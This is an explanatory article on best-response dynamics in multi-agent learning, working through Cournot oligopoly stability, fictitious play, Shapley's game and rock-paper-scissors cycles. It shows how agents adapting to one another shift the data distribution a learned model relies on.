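# Best-response dynamics in multi-agent learning and the shift away from training data

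## Best responses, equilibria and the data a learner is trained on

In best-response dynamics, several agents interact repeatedly, and each keeps switching to whatever does best against what the others are currently doing. The idea goes back to the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described firms that choose output in response to one another. It now matters for machine learning because many of these agents are programs that learned their behaviour from data, such as pricing algorithms, credit models and game-playing systems. When one of them changes its behaviour, the data the others receive also change. A model that fitted last year's data can then encounter situations that were rare or absent in its training, even though nobody has altered the model and nothing outside the agents has changed.

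### Games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing among the actions. A player with a pure strategy always picks the same action, while a player with a mixed strategy picks at random with fixed probabilities.

Suppose two people walk towards each other along a corridor every morning, and each keeps either to the left or to the right. They pass easily if both keep left, and more slowly if both keep right, because there is a door on that side. If they choose differently, they bump into each other. The table gives the first walker's payoff, then the second's.

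| | Second keeps Left | Second keeps Right |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps Left** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First keeps Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others are doing. In the corridor, Left yields 2 and Right yields 0 against someone who keeps left, so Left is the best response there, while Right is the best response to someone who keeps right. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no one gains by changing alone. The corridor has two equilibria in pure strategies, both Left and both Right. Both walkers would prefer the first, but the second is also an equilibrium because a walker who moved to the left alone would drop from 1 to 0. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each walker keeps left with probability 1/3. Left and Right then both yield 2/3 on average,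 so neither walker gains by changing.

### Three forms of the dynamics

An equilibrium is a state of rest. How the players get there, and whether they get there at all, depends on who revises when.

In the sequential form, players revise their choices in turn, and the order can determine which equilibrium they reach. Suppose the first walker in the corridor starts on the left and the second on the right. If the first walker revises first, she moves right and both stay there. If the second revises first, both end up on the left.

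In the simultaneous form, all players revise at once, each responding to what the others did last. From the same start, the first walker moves right while the second moves left, and they collide again. The next morning they both switch back and collide once more, and they repeat this for ever without reaching either of the two equilibria. The same cycling occurs in many other games. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies randomly drawn potential games, in which a single function of everyone's actions tracks each player's gain from a switch. It proves that two players with enough actions will, with high probability, start alternating like this within a few steps. In its simulations with three or more players, the probability of reaching an equilibrium rose towards one as the number of actions grew.

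The order in which players take turns can also affect whether they reach an equilibrium at all, not only which one they reach. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, compared a fixed rotation of players with a random order. In potential games, both lead to an equilibrium. Across all games with more than two players, as the games get larger, the fixed rotation reaches a pure equilibrium in a fraction of games that approaches zero, while the random order reaches one in almost every game that has one. A fixed rotation can trap the players in a loop that a random order would eventually break. These results apply to games with payoffs drawn independently at random, which the payoffs in a real market are not. They still show that any description of a multi-agent system should include the timing of updates,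 because omitting it can reverse the conclusion about whether the players reach an equilibrium.

In the third form, a small share of a large population revises at each moment. Suppose 40% of the people in the building keep left. Against a random passer-by, the average payoff is then 0.8 for Left and 0.6 for Right, so anyone who reconsiders will choose Left. If a tenth of the people reconsider, the share on the left rises from 40% to 46%. The population therefore shifts gradually, even though each person who changes sides does so all at once. The equation for this shift is in the discussion of conventions.

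All three forms assume short-sighted players, who respond to what the others do now and ignore how the others will react. This is a strong assumption about people, but a fair first description of a program whose operators refit it to the latest data at regular intervals.

### What a learner takes for granted

Most machine-learning methods choose a model by minimising its average error on a fixed set of training data. Low error on those data suggests low error in use only if the distribution they came from (the training distribution) matches the distribution of situations the learner meets in use (the deployment distribution). In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) distinguish two assumptions that practitioners rarely state. Exogeneity means that the learner's behaviour does not affect the process generating the data. Stationarity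 means that the distribution stays the same through training, testing and deployment. The usual safeguard, testing on data held back from training, checks neither assumption because those data come from the same source and period as the training data.

A reinforcement learner gathers its own data, but that data still depends on the opponents it trains against. The learner observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, to collect more reward over time. Opponents often come from self-play, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the agent meets only one kind of opponent. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that some researchers use the term more loosely, for agents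 that merely share a learning algorithm.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment's rules and rewards stay fixed. This assumption still holds when other agents follow unchanging policies, even random ones, because the learner can treat them as part of the environment. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) conclude in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that single-agent methods suffice in this case. The assumption fails when the other agents learn, because their policies then change.

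### How other agents enter the data

The reason is visible once one writes down the probability of what the learner experiences. Let τ stand for a whole sequence of observations and actions. At step t the agents observe the state sₜ; the learner takes action aₜ and the others take actions bₜ. Write π for the learner's policy, σ for the others' policies, and P for the environment's rules, which give the probability of the next state. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a factorisation that reads, in this notation:

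p(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) × σ(bₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. Each step contributes one factor for the learner, one for the others and one for the environment. The learner's and the others' factors are separate because the agents choose at the same moment, without seeing one another's current action.

Now let the others switch from σ to a new policy σ′, and hold everything else fixed. Dividing the new probability of a sequence by the old one gives:

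p′(τ) / p(τ) = ∏ₜ [ σ′(bₜ | sₜ) / σ(bₜ | sₜ) ]

The starting state, the learner's policy and the environment's rules all cancel. The remaining ratio depends only on the other agents' behavior, and it equals 1 for every sequence only if they behave exactly as before in every situation that can arise. If their behavior changes in any of those situations, the learner gets a different distribution of experience under the same rules.

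Because these probabilities are multiplied, small changes compound over long sequences. If the others used to take some action with probability 0.9 at each step and now take it with probability 0.8, a run of twenty such actions becomes about ten times rarer. Where σ gave an action zero probability, sequences containing it never occurred in training, and collecting more data from the old period would not have supplied them.

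Often the learner does not track the others' actions separately. What it then takes for the rules of the environment is an average over their behaviour:

Q(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over everything the others might do. The true rules P can stay fixed while the apparent rules Q change with every update of σ. Rewards that depend on everyone's actions change in the same way. Researchers call multi-agent learning non-stationary because of these changes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that, as a result, an agent's expected return can change even if its own policy stays fixed, and that the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods no longer hold. How fast the apparent rules change depends partly on the update schedule. Kim and colleagues point out that they change faster when the agents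 collect fewer sequences between updates.

A one-line predictor is enough to see how large the damage can be. Suppose a program must guess before each round whether an opponent will play Left or Right, and during training the opponent plays Left 90% of the time, with no pattern from round to round. The most accurate rule is to guess Left every time. It is right in 90% of rounds, in training and on held-back rounds alike. Then the opponent switches to Right for good. The rules of the game are the same and so is the program, and its accuracy is 0%. (Had the opponent moved only to playing Right nine times in ten, it would be 10%.)

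Hedged predictions reduce the drop in performance after the switch but do not prevent it. If a program gives Left a probability of 0.9, its average logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for misplaced confidence, rises from about 0.33 before the switch to 2.30 after it. A program that had learned nothing and always gave each option a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 throughout.

### Endogenous and exogenous shift

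The calculation does not explain why the opponent switched. If the opponent profits whenever the program guesses wrong, its best response to a program that always guesses Left is Right, and the program's own behaviour caused the switch. This is endogenous shift, a change in the data distribution caused by agents responding to the learner or to one another. If the opponent switched because Left is a road that closes for the winter, the shift is exogenous, meaning that its cause lies outside the agents' interaction.

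Accuracy falls to zero in both cases, and the records of past rounds would look identical. The cases differ once the operators refit the program. In the winter case, the new version guesses Right and stays correct until spring. In the other case, σ depends on π in the notation above, so the new version makes Left the best response again and the refit itself causes the next failure.

Textbook examples of shift are mostly exogenous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the case of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives population ageing. Shift can also be exogenous when other agents are involved. In another example from the 2025 paper, a hospital robot moves from working with staff to working with patients. The patients behave very differently from the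 staff, but that difference already existed and is not an adaptation to the robot.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a case from robot control in which the shift is endogenous in the strict sense. Engineers record how other agents move around a machine that runs one controller, and use the recordings to work out how much safety margin the machine needs. Once they install the margin, the machine moves differently and the other agents react to it, so the recordings that justified the margin no longer describe how those agents move.

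Real systems usually face both kinds at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the mixture directly. If θ is the model in use at time t, the data come from

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) × D(θ) + αₜ × Pₜ

where D(θ) is the distribution that arises in response to the model, Pₜ is a distribution that moves for outside reasons such as seasonal effects or market forces, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the outside part. (Pₜ is a distribution of data here, unlike the rules P above.) Lee and Zrnic then ask when repeated retraining, refitting a model again and again on data produced while its previous version was in use, keeps up. Under standard conditions on the loss function, the answer turns on different quantities at the two ends. Where the shift is mostly exogenous, what counts is how fast the outside world moves. Where it is mostly endogenous, what counts is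 how strongly the data react to the model, and more frequent retraining is no cure for a strong reaction.

### Where the process can end

The agents may reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them has a reason to change strategy and the distribution of the data stops changing. A model refitted at that point stays accurate, but one fitted earlier may be inaccurate, because the agents' behaviour in equilibrium can differ from anything they did before reaching it.

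Play may also cycle, as it does when the two walkers revise at the same moment. Each agent's latest fit is then out of date by the time the agent uses it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds a further possibility, chaos, meaning motion that never repeats and depends sensitively on the starting point. The paper reports no known instance in the frontier AI systems of the time, though theoretical work finds chaos in many simple learning rules. Chaos poses the same basic difficulty for a learner as a cycle, since the distribution never settles, but it has no repeating pattern that a learner with a longer memory could pick up.

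Finally, a system that has settled may move to a different equilibrium. Most coordination problems have several equilibria, and Trivedi and colleagues argue that introducing a capable AI system can tip a group from one to another, with details such as timing and scale determining which one it reaches. They base this on threshold models of social change and have not measured it in deployed systems. If it does happen, data from the long stable period beforehand gives a learner little warning. For example, years of records from a corridor where everyone keeps right contain almost nothing about how the same people walk once most of them keep left.

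## Firms that choose output in response to one another

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Cournot imagined two proprietors who each own a spring and sell the same water in the same market, with no production costs. The price depends on how much they sell in total. One proprietor chooses his most profitable quantity given the other's, then the other responds, and so on in turn. Cournot concluded that a proprietor who strayed from the equilibrium would return to it through "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude". He also worked out the equilibrium price for any number of producers, but did not ask whether the reactions still decline when there are more than two, and they do not if demand is linear and all the producers revise at once.

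### Two, three and four firms

Suppose the price is 120 minus total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that produces q while the others together produce R earns q × (120 − q − R). This profit is highest at q = 60 − R/2, which is the firm's best response. With n firms, the only equilibrium has each producing 120/(n + 1).

The table gives each firm's output when all the firms start at the same level and revise simultaneously.

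| Round | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 26.25 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 20 | 20.63 |
| 4 | 41.25 | 40 | 29.06 |
| 5 | 39.38 | 20 | 16.41 |
| *Equilibrium* | *40* | *30* | *24* |

The two firms start 20 units away from their equilibrium and approach it quickly. The three firms alternate between 40 and 20 forever. The four firms start only one unit away and move further away every round.

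A single number explains all three runs. Let d be the amount by which each firm's output exceeds the equilibrium. Each firm sees the others producing (n − 1) × d too much between them, and its best response offsets half of that:

new d = −(n − 1)/2 × old d

The minus sign means that too much output in one round leads to too little in the next. The factor (n − 1)/2 is 0.5 for two firms, 1 for three and 1.5 for four, so the error halves, stays the same size or grows by half each round. Each firm's correction would be right if it were the only one correcting, but all of them correct the same excess, so the market overshoots more when there are more firms.

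The result does not depend on equal starting points. Puu (2006), in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem*, separates the process into two parts. The differences in output between firms with equal costs halve every round, however many firms there are, while the distance of total output from its equilibrium level is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2. Four firms that start at 34, 14, 24 and 24 converge because their total equals the equilibrium total of 96. In the next round they produce 29, 19, 24 and 24. But any error in their total, however small, would grow.

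Economists usually credit this threshold to Theocharis, who published it in 1960. The Swedish economist Palander had stated it in 1939, and in a more general form. If f′ is the slope of a firm's best response to the others' total output, his condition for stability is that (n − 1) × f′ lies between −1 and 1. With linear demand and constant costs the slope is −1/2, which gives the factor above. (The matrix form, for agents that affect one another unequally, belongs with the predictors that retrain together.)

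### When output cannot fall below zero

The four firms' outputs cannot keep moving further from equilibrium forever, because no firm can produce a negative amount. In the table's run, the formula gives −14.4 units each in round 9, so the firms produce nothing. Each firm then responds to the lack of competition with the monopoly output of 60, which brings the total to 240 and drives the price to zero. They all shut down again in the following round and continue to alternate between 0 and 60. They earn nothing in any of these rounds, whereas each would earn 576 at equilibrium.

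When firms have different costs, Puu notes that the higher-cost producers may drop out and leave a stable monopoly or duopoly. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that, when demand is linear, the process always ends either at the equilibrium or in a two-round cycle, regardless of the number of firms or their costs.

A two-round cycle should be easy to learn, so Puu supposes that the firms notice it and start responding to what the others did two rounds ago, expecting to see that again. In the example, outputs of 0 and then 60 now lead to 60, 0, 0, 60, 60, 0 and so on, a cycle of four rounds. If the firms learn that pattern too, its length doubles again. Puu proves that the equilibrium is the only repeating pattern that the firms can all anticipate correctly while responding to it. This result applies to firms that can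 only learn from past data. Puu also takes it to refute the economists' assumption of rational expectations (that agents correctly foresee the results of their own and others' actions), which goes too far because firms that worked out the equilibrium from the demand curve would foresee correctly.

### Moving one at a time

The same four firms settle if they take turns adjusting output. If each starts at 25, the first moves to 22.5, the second to 23.75, the third to 24.38 and the fourth to 24.69. After a second round, all four are within half a unit of 24.

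The reason is that the Cournot game is a potential game. Its potential function changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone switches. For the market above it is

Φ = 120 × Σᵢ qᵢ − Σᵢ qᵢ² − Σ_{i<j} qᵢqⱼ

where the last sum runs over every pair of firms. The terms that contain firm i's output are 120qᵢ − qᵢ² − qᵢR, with R again the others' total, and these are exactly the firm's profit. So if firm i changes its output and the others stay put, Φ and the firm's profit change by the same amount. Profit as a function of the firm's own output is a parabola that peaks at the best response b, and a move from q to b therefore raises Φ by (q − b)².

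With four firms, Φ reaches its maximum of 5,760 at the equilibrium. When each firm produces 25, Φ is 5,750, and the four moves of the first pass raise it to 5,756.25, 5,757.81, 5,758.20 and 5,758.30. Each move raises Φ by the square of the move's size, so the squares of all the moves add up to no more than 10. The moves must therefore shrink towards zero, and the firms approach the equilibrium, the only point at which none of them wants to move.

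Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games as a general class in 1996. They showed that if the number of actions is finite, players who improve their payoffs one at a time must eventually stop at a pure equilibrium. Every improvement raises the potential, so the players never repeat a combination of actions, and there are only finitely many combinations.

This argument does not cover simultaneous moves. When all four firms cut output from 25 to 22.5 at once, each expects to gain 6.25, which would be correct if the others kept their output at 25. But Φ falls from 5,750 to 5,737.5.

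### Simultaneous moves in random potential games

When two players in a random potential game move simultaneously, they usually end up in a two-round cycle. A theorem by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also bounds how long this takes. For any small probability ε, if the players have enough actions to choose from, they reach the cycle within log ε / log(3/4) rounds with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05, that is about ten rounds.

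The linear Cournot duopoly also has two players and a potential function, but it converges because it has only one equilibrium. The proof splits a simultaneous run of a two-player game into two separate chains of single moves. The first player's choice in round 1 depends only on the second player's starting choice, the second player's choice in round 2 depends only on that choice in round 1, and so on. The remaining choices form the other chain. The potential rises along each chain until the chain stops at an equilibrium. If the chains stop at different equilibria, one player plays its part of the first equilibrium while the other plays its part of the second, and they swap every round, like the two walkers in the corridor. This is likely in a large random game, which has many equilibria, but it cannot happen in the linear duopoly.

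With three players the chains no longer separate, because each response depends on two other players' choices. Most of the simulated three-player games settled, but there is no proof for this case, and three Cournot firms never settle. One difference is that the payoffs of neighbouring actions in a random game are unrelated, while a firm in a market earns nearly the same profit if it produces slightly more. The simulations are therefore not a reliable guide to how markets will behave.

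### Smaller steps and inertia

The threshold also depends on the firms going all the way to their best response in one step. If each firm covers only a fraction k of the distance, the error changes by

new d = [1 − k(n + 1)/2] × old d

and the process is stable as long as k is below 4/(n + 1). For four firms the limit is 0.8. At k = 0.5 they go from 25 to 23.75 to 24.06, and the oscillation soon dies out.

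McManus and Quandt made this objection to Theocharis in 1961. They let firms adjust continuously, at a speed proportional to the distance from the best response. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) recount in *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets* that the classical model is then stable for any number of firms and any adjustment speeds. Fisher reached the same conclusion that year but added that the tendency to instability still rises with the number of sellers. Villanova and colleagues dismiss this remark with "whatever that means", but the formula above gives it at least one clear meaning. The largest safe step, 4/(n + 1), shrinks with every firm that enters, so nine firms can cover only 40% of the distance to the best response at a time.

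Inertia also leads firms to the equilibrium. Suppose each firm independently has some chance in each round of having to keep its previous output. Huck, Normann and Oechssler proved in 1999 that this process reaches the equilibrium from any starting point, as long as that chance is strictly between zero and one, and they draw on the proof in *Stability of the Cournot Process* (2002). Eventually there is a stretch of rounds in which the firms happen to move one at a time, and such moves raise the potential. Once the firms reach the equilibrium, they stay there. With four firms and a one-in-three chance of being stuck, the error in total output is multiplied on average by −2/3 each round, instead of −3/2 without inertia.

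### Students in the role of firms

Huck and colleagues tested these predictions in a laboratory at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1997. Each of 48 students ran a firm in one of twelve four-firm markets and chose its output for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output (never below zero) and each unit cost 1 to make, so in equilibrium each firm produces 19.8 and the market 79.2. After every round the students learned the total output of the other three firms, the price and their own profit. To make best responses easy to find, the researchers also gave them an on-screen calculator with a button that showed the most profitable reply to any output of the others. The students used it in about two rounds out of three.

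In six of the markets, every student could change output in every round, and the theory predicts that total output will end up swinging between 0 and 198. In the other six, each student had a one-in-three chance each round of having to repeat their previous output, and the theory predicts convergence. The researchers paid every student a fixed sum per round on top of profits, in case the predicted swings kept profits near zero and discouraged them.

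The swings never came.

| | Free to revise every round | Stuck one time in three |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by best responses | Swings between 0 and 198 | Convergence to 79.2 |
| Mean total output, last 20 rounds | 83.98 | 82.56 |
| Standard deviation, first half | 13.57 | 16.41 |
| Standard deviation, second half | 8.15 | 10.00 |

Total output in both kinds of market ended 4 to 6% above the equilibrium, with no significant difference between them, and varied less in the second half than in the first. The most common individual choice was in the range around 19.8. The students did not manage to collude by holding total output down to 49.5, the level that maximises joint profit. In an early draft of the paper, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) counted only two occasions on which a market's output was that low.

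Imposed inertia cannot explain the stability, because the markets without it were just as stable. Only about 5% of the students' revisions went exactly to the best response. Most went part of the way, which would be stabilising by itself. But in the markets with free revision, 21.5% went in the opposite direction, which partial adjustment cannot explain.

They also tested fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player best-responds to the average of the opponents' past play. Averaging damps the swings, and the rule converges in every potential game. The rule reproduced the overall behaviour of the markets well, including how closely one round's total followed the last. It did not explain what individual students did, because nearly half of their revisions went in the opposite direction from the one it predicted.

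A mixture of best response and imitation best explained individual choices, where imitation means partly copying the average output of the other three firms. In the free markets, the estimated weights were 0.43 for best response and 0.32 for imitation, with almost no weight on fictitious play. Pure imitation doesn't change total output, because the firms only move towards one another. For the total, the weight on best response therefore acts as the step size k, with the same limit of 0.8. The weight on best response is 0.57 when the two weights are rescaled to add up to one. In simulations with that weight, the firms came within 1% of the equilibrium in 6.5 rounds on average, compared with 25.8 for best response with inertia.

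The mixture does not explain everything. With these weights, it implies a correlation of about −0.44 between total outputs in consecutive rounds of the free markets, but the observed correlation was −0.04. Huck and colleagues warn against judging such an ad hoc rule on one experiment. Other experiments have had mixed results. In Cox and Walker's 1998 duopolies, subjects converged to the equilibrium when it was stable in theory and almost never came near it when it was unstable. Rassenti and colleagues found no convergence in individual outputs among five firms with unequal costs.

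So people do not reliably avoid the instability, and those who did avoid it did so because they did not follow the best-response rule that produces it, even with a button that computed the best response for them. The Berlin result is therefore poor evidence that a market would be stable if it were made up of programs that always play the exact best response to the latest data. Price-setting software often learns in other ways, though, which the discussion of pricing algorithms covers.

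### A price forecaster and a third firm

Return to the market with a price of 120 minus total output, and suppose someone who is not a participant wants to forecast the next price. The record comes from the two firms that started at 60 each, and it reads 0, 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and so on towards 40. Every price in it satisfies

next price = 60 − (current price)/2

so a straight line fits the data perfectly. Its error is zero on the training rounds and on any later two-firm rounds held back as a test.

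Once the two firms have settled at an output of 40 each, a third firm enters and produces 20, its best response to them. All three then keep revising their outputs simultaneously. With three firms, the true rule is next price = 60 − current price, and the forecast is too high by half the current price.

| Round | Price before | Forecast | Actual price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
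| 2 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The pattern continues forever. The average error is 15, half the average price of 30. A cruder forecaster that had learned to predict 40 every time would do better, with an average error of 10. Checking the inputs for unfamiliar values would not help, because the change is in the relation between one price and the next, and prices of 20 and 40 are well within the training data's range of 0 to 60.

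Two rounds of new data are enough to refit the line, and the new line is exact as long as no firm acts on it. But suppose the firms start responding to the outputs it predicts for the next round instead of those of the last round. If the price is 20, the line predicts a price of 40, which implies that every firm will produce less. Each firm responds by producing more than predicted, and the price stays at 20. A line refitted to these rounds would predict that the price never changes. If the firms believed this, they would go back to responding to current outputs, and the price would start alternating again. Each refitted line matches the previous rounds but is wrong by 20 in every round that follows. Only a forecast of 30, the equilibrium price, would still be right after the firms acted on it.

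## Shapley's game and rock-paper-scissors, where play keeps cycling

The Cournot firms overshoot because each responds only to the last round. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds instead to the whole record of the opponent's play. Such a player is in effect a model refitted after every round to all the data so far. Krishna and Sjöström (1995) recount in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the rule began as a tool for computing the value of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It also describes short-sighted players who learn as they go.

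### Zero-sum games, where the average settles

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The players' actions can still keep cycling in longer and longer stretches, as they do in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. If both players start with Rock and change only when another action does strictly better against the record, they play Rock for 1 round, Paper for 3, Scissors for 6, Rock for 9, Paper for 12 and so on, with each stretch after the second three rounds longer than the one before. The hundredth stretch lasts 297 rounds, but that is only 2% of the 14,851 rounds played by its end. Each action's share of the record therefore approaches one third.

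Robinson's proof works by induction on the size of the payoff table. A version in continuous time is much shorter. Let x and y be the two players' past frequencies, and let A be the table of payments from the second player to the first. Against y, the first player can get at most U = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ. Against x, the second player can hold the payment down to L = minⱼ (xA)ⱼ. U is never below L, and they are equal only in equilibrium. If the frequencies move towards the current best responses i and j, then U changes at the rate Aᵢⱼ − U and L at the rate Aᵢⱼ − L, which gives

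d(U − L)/dt = −(U − L)

The gap therefore shrinks to zero. The term Aᵢⱼ cancels because both players' payoffs come from the same table, but it may not cancel in games that are not zero-sum.

When play proceeds in separate rounds, convergence can be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/√t. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with a game in which, for some ways of breaking ties, the error falls only as fast as t^(−1/n), where n is the number of actions. With ten actions, halving the error can take about a thousand times as many rounds.

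### Shapley's counterexample

Some theorists conjectured that the averages would converge in every game. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published one in which they do not.

| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **First plays B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First plays C** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The first player wants to match the second player's letter. The second wants to choose the letter just before the first player's, with C counting as the letter before A. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each letter with probability 1/3.

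If both start with A and use fictitious play, they pass through six combinations and then begin again.

| First plays | Second plays | Rounds, first lap | Rounds, second lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 29 |
| A | C | 2 | 44 |
| C | C | 4 | 66 |
| C | B | 7 | 98 |
| B | B | 12 | 145 |
| B | A | 19 | 214 |

In the fourth row of the first lap, the second player has just moved to B because the first player has now played C four times and A only three times. The first player would do best to switch to B at once, but has seen six Cs and no Bs from the second player, and so keeps playing C for seven rounds, until the Bs outnumber the Cs. By then the first player has played C eleven times. Once the first player does switch to B, the second player waits twelve rounds, until the first player's Bs outnumber those eleven Cs. Each player's delay adds more old moves to the record, so the other player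 takes longer to switch.

From the fifth stretch on, the length of each stretch is the sum of the previous length, the length three places back, and 3. For example, 29 = 19 + 7 + 3. The stretches therefore grow by a factor θ of about 1.466, which solves θ³ = θ² + 1, and each lap takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before. This is the rate Shapley calculated.

In Shapley's game the latest stretch always makes up nearly a third of the record, whereas in ordinary rock-paper-scissors each new stretch becomes a negligible part of it. The averages therefore never settle, and each letter's share keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. The players earn more between them this way than in equilibrium, because one of them earns 1 in every round, while in equilibrium their combined earnings would be only 2/3 on average.

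Shapley thought that a game needs elements of both coordination and competition to produce this failure, and at least three actions per player to give enough variety. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, list other classes besides potential games in which fictitious play settles, such as two-player games with two actions each and games solvable by eliminating dominated strategies. Krishna and Sjöström proved that when play cycles in a game that is not zero-sum, its averages generally cannot converge to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two actions.

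### Rock-paper-scissors when a loss costs more than a win earns

A single population can produce the same kind of cycle. Suppose people from a large population play rock-paper-scissors against one another, and at each moment a small share of them switch to the best response. If x is the current mix of actions and b(x) the best response to it, then

dx/dt = b(x) − x

According to the review of Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, continuous-time fictitious play reduces to this equation, where x is the average of past play instead of the current mix.

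Let a win earn 1, a tie 0, and a loss −c, and let V be the payoff of the best action against the current mix. As the population moves towards that action, V changes at a rate equal to the action's payoff against itself minus V. The action ties with itself, so that payoff is 0 and dV/dt = −V. V therefore goes to zero whatever c is, and where the population ends up depends on which mixes have V = 0.

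If c = 1, the only equilibrium mix is one third of each action, because against any other mix at least one action earns more than zero. The population spirals into this equilibrium.

If c = 2, every action loses 1/3 on average against the equal mix, so V is −1/3 there. A population that strays slightly from equilibrium moves further away as V rises towards zero. The mixes with V = 0 now form a triangle around the equilibrium, and the population approaches it from the inside and the outside alike. This triangle is an example of a Shapley polygon, a closed loop that best-response dynamics follow. Its corners are:

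| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Next best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | Paper |
| 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 | Scissors |
| 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | Rock |

The population moves from one corner to the next in the time it takes half its members to revise. Each action's share ranges from 14% to 57% over a full lap but averages exactly one third, the same as in equilibrium.

### Average play, current play and pooled data

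Whether the long-run average of play converges in such a game depends on how the players weigh the past. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (*Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, 2009) show that if all past rounds count equally, the average moves around the Shapley polygon more and more slowly but never settles. If recent rounds count for more, the players' beliefs cycle at a constant speed and the long-run average of play converges. As this discounting of the past weakens, the long-run average approaches a point that Benaïm and colleagues call the TASP, the time average of the Shapley polygon.

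The TASP can be hard to tell from an equilibrium. In one example from Benaïm and colleagues, the equilibrium shares are 28%, 31% and 41%, and the TASP is about 29%, 34% and 37%. They use this similarity to explain some puzzling laboratory results on prices. In a 2003 experiment by Cason and Friedman, the pooled prices looked very much like the mixed equilibrium, but a later analysis of the same data found clear cycles. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* also reports average play close to equilibrium alongside strong cycles, for subjects who played three-action games in fixed pairs.

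A model trained on pooled records of the triangle above would predict one third for each action. That is correct as a long-run average, but at a corner it underestimates the most common action by 24 percentage points. An agent that relied on the model would have no reason to prefer Rock, Paper or Scissors. Choosing at random, it would lose 1/3 per round on average, while an agent that knew the current mix would lose nothing.

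Pooled data are a worse guide in Shapley's game, because the next action is always the one that has been rare so far. The table shows, just before each switch, a model fitted to all of the second player's past choices. The loss is logarithmic, as for the earlier one-line predictor, and a model that gave each letter a probability of 1/3 would have a loss of 1.10.

| Rounds in the data | What the second player does next | Probability in the model | Loss per round |
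|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | C for 110 rounds | 8% | 2.51 |
| 184 | B for 243 rounds | 10% | 2.27 |
| 427 | A for 529 rounds | 11% | 2.16 |

Refitting more often helps only partly. The first player in effect refits this model after every round, and still guesses wrong in the first 98 of the 243 rounds of B. A rule that predicts a repeat of the last round would make three mistakes in all 882 rounds. But if both players based their choices on that rule, the second player would switch letters every two rounds, and the rule would be right only half the time.

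### Cycles in the laboratory

Best-response cycles also appear among people. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) ran eleven sessions with eight students each. Each student played against the average mix of the whole group. A coloured triangle on the student's screen showed how much every possible mixture would earn at that moment, and the student clicked on the mixture they wanted. Each period lasted three minutes.

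The experiment used three games with the same equilibrium, 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors, and the same equilibrium payoff of 48. They differed in how wins and losses compared with a tie. In the stable game, wins earned 60, 60 or 30 more than a tie, and losses earned 12, 12 or 6 less. One unstable game swapped these amounts, and the other also reversed which action beats which. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer's test for such games predicts lasting cycles if the product of the three losses is larger than the product of the three wins.

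Cason and colleagues also varied how fast the students could change their mixtures. In the slow condition, a mixture took ten seconds to move from one corner of the triangle to another, and in the instant condition it moved immediately. In two other conditions, the students played in nine-second rounds and all moved simultaneously. The researchers ran six sessions for each combination of game and condition that they tested.

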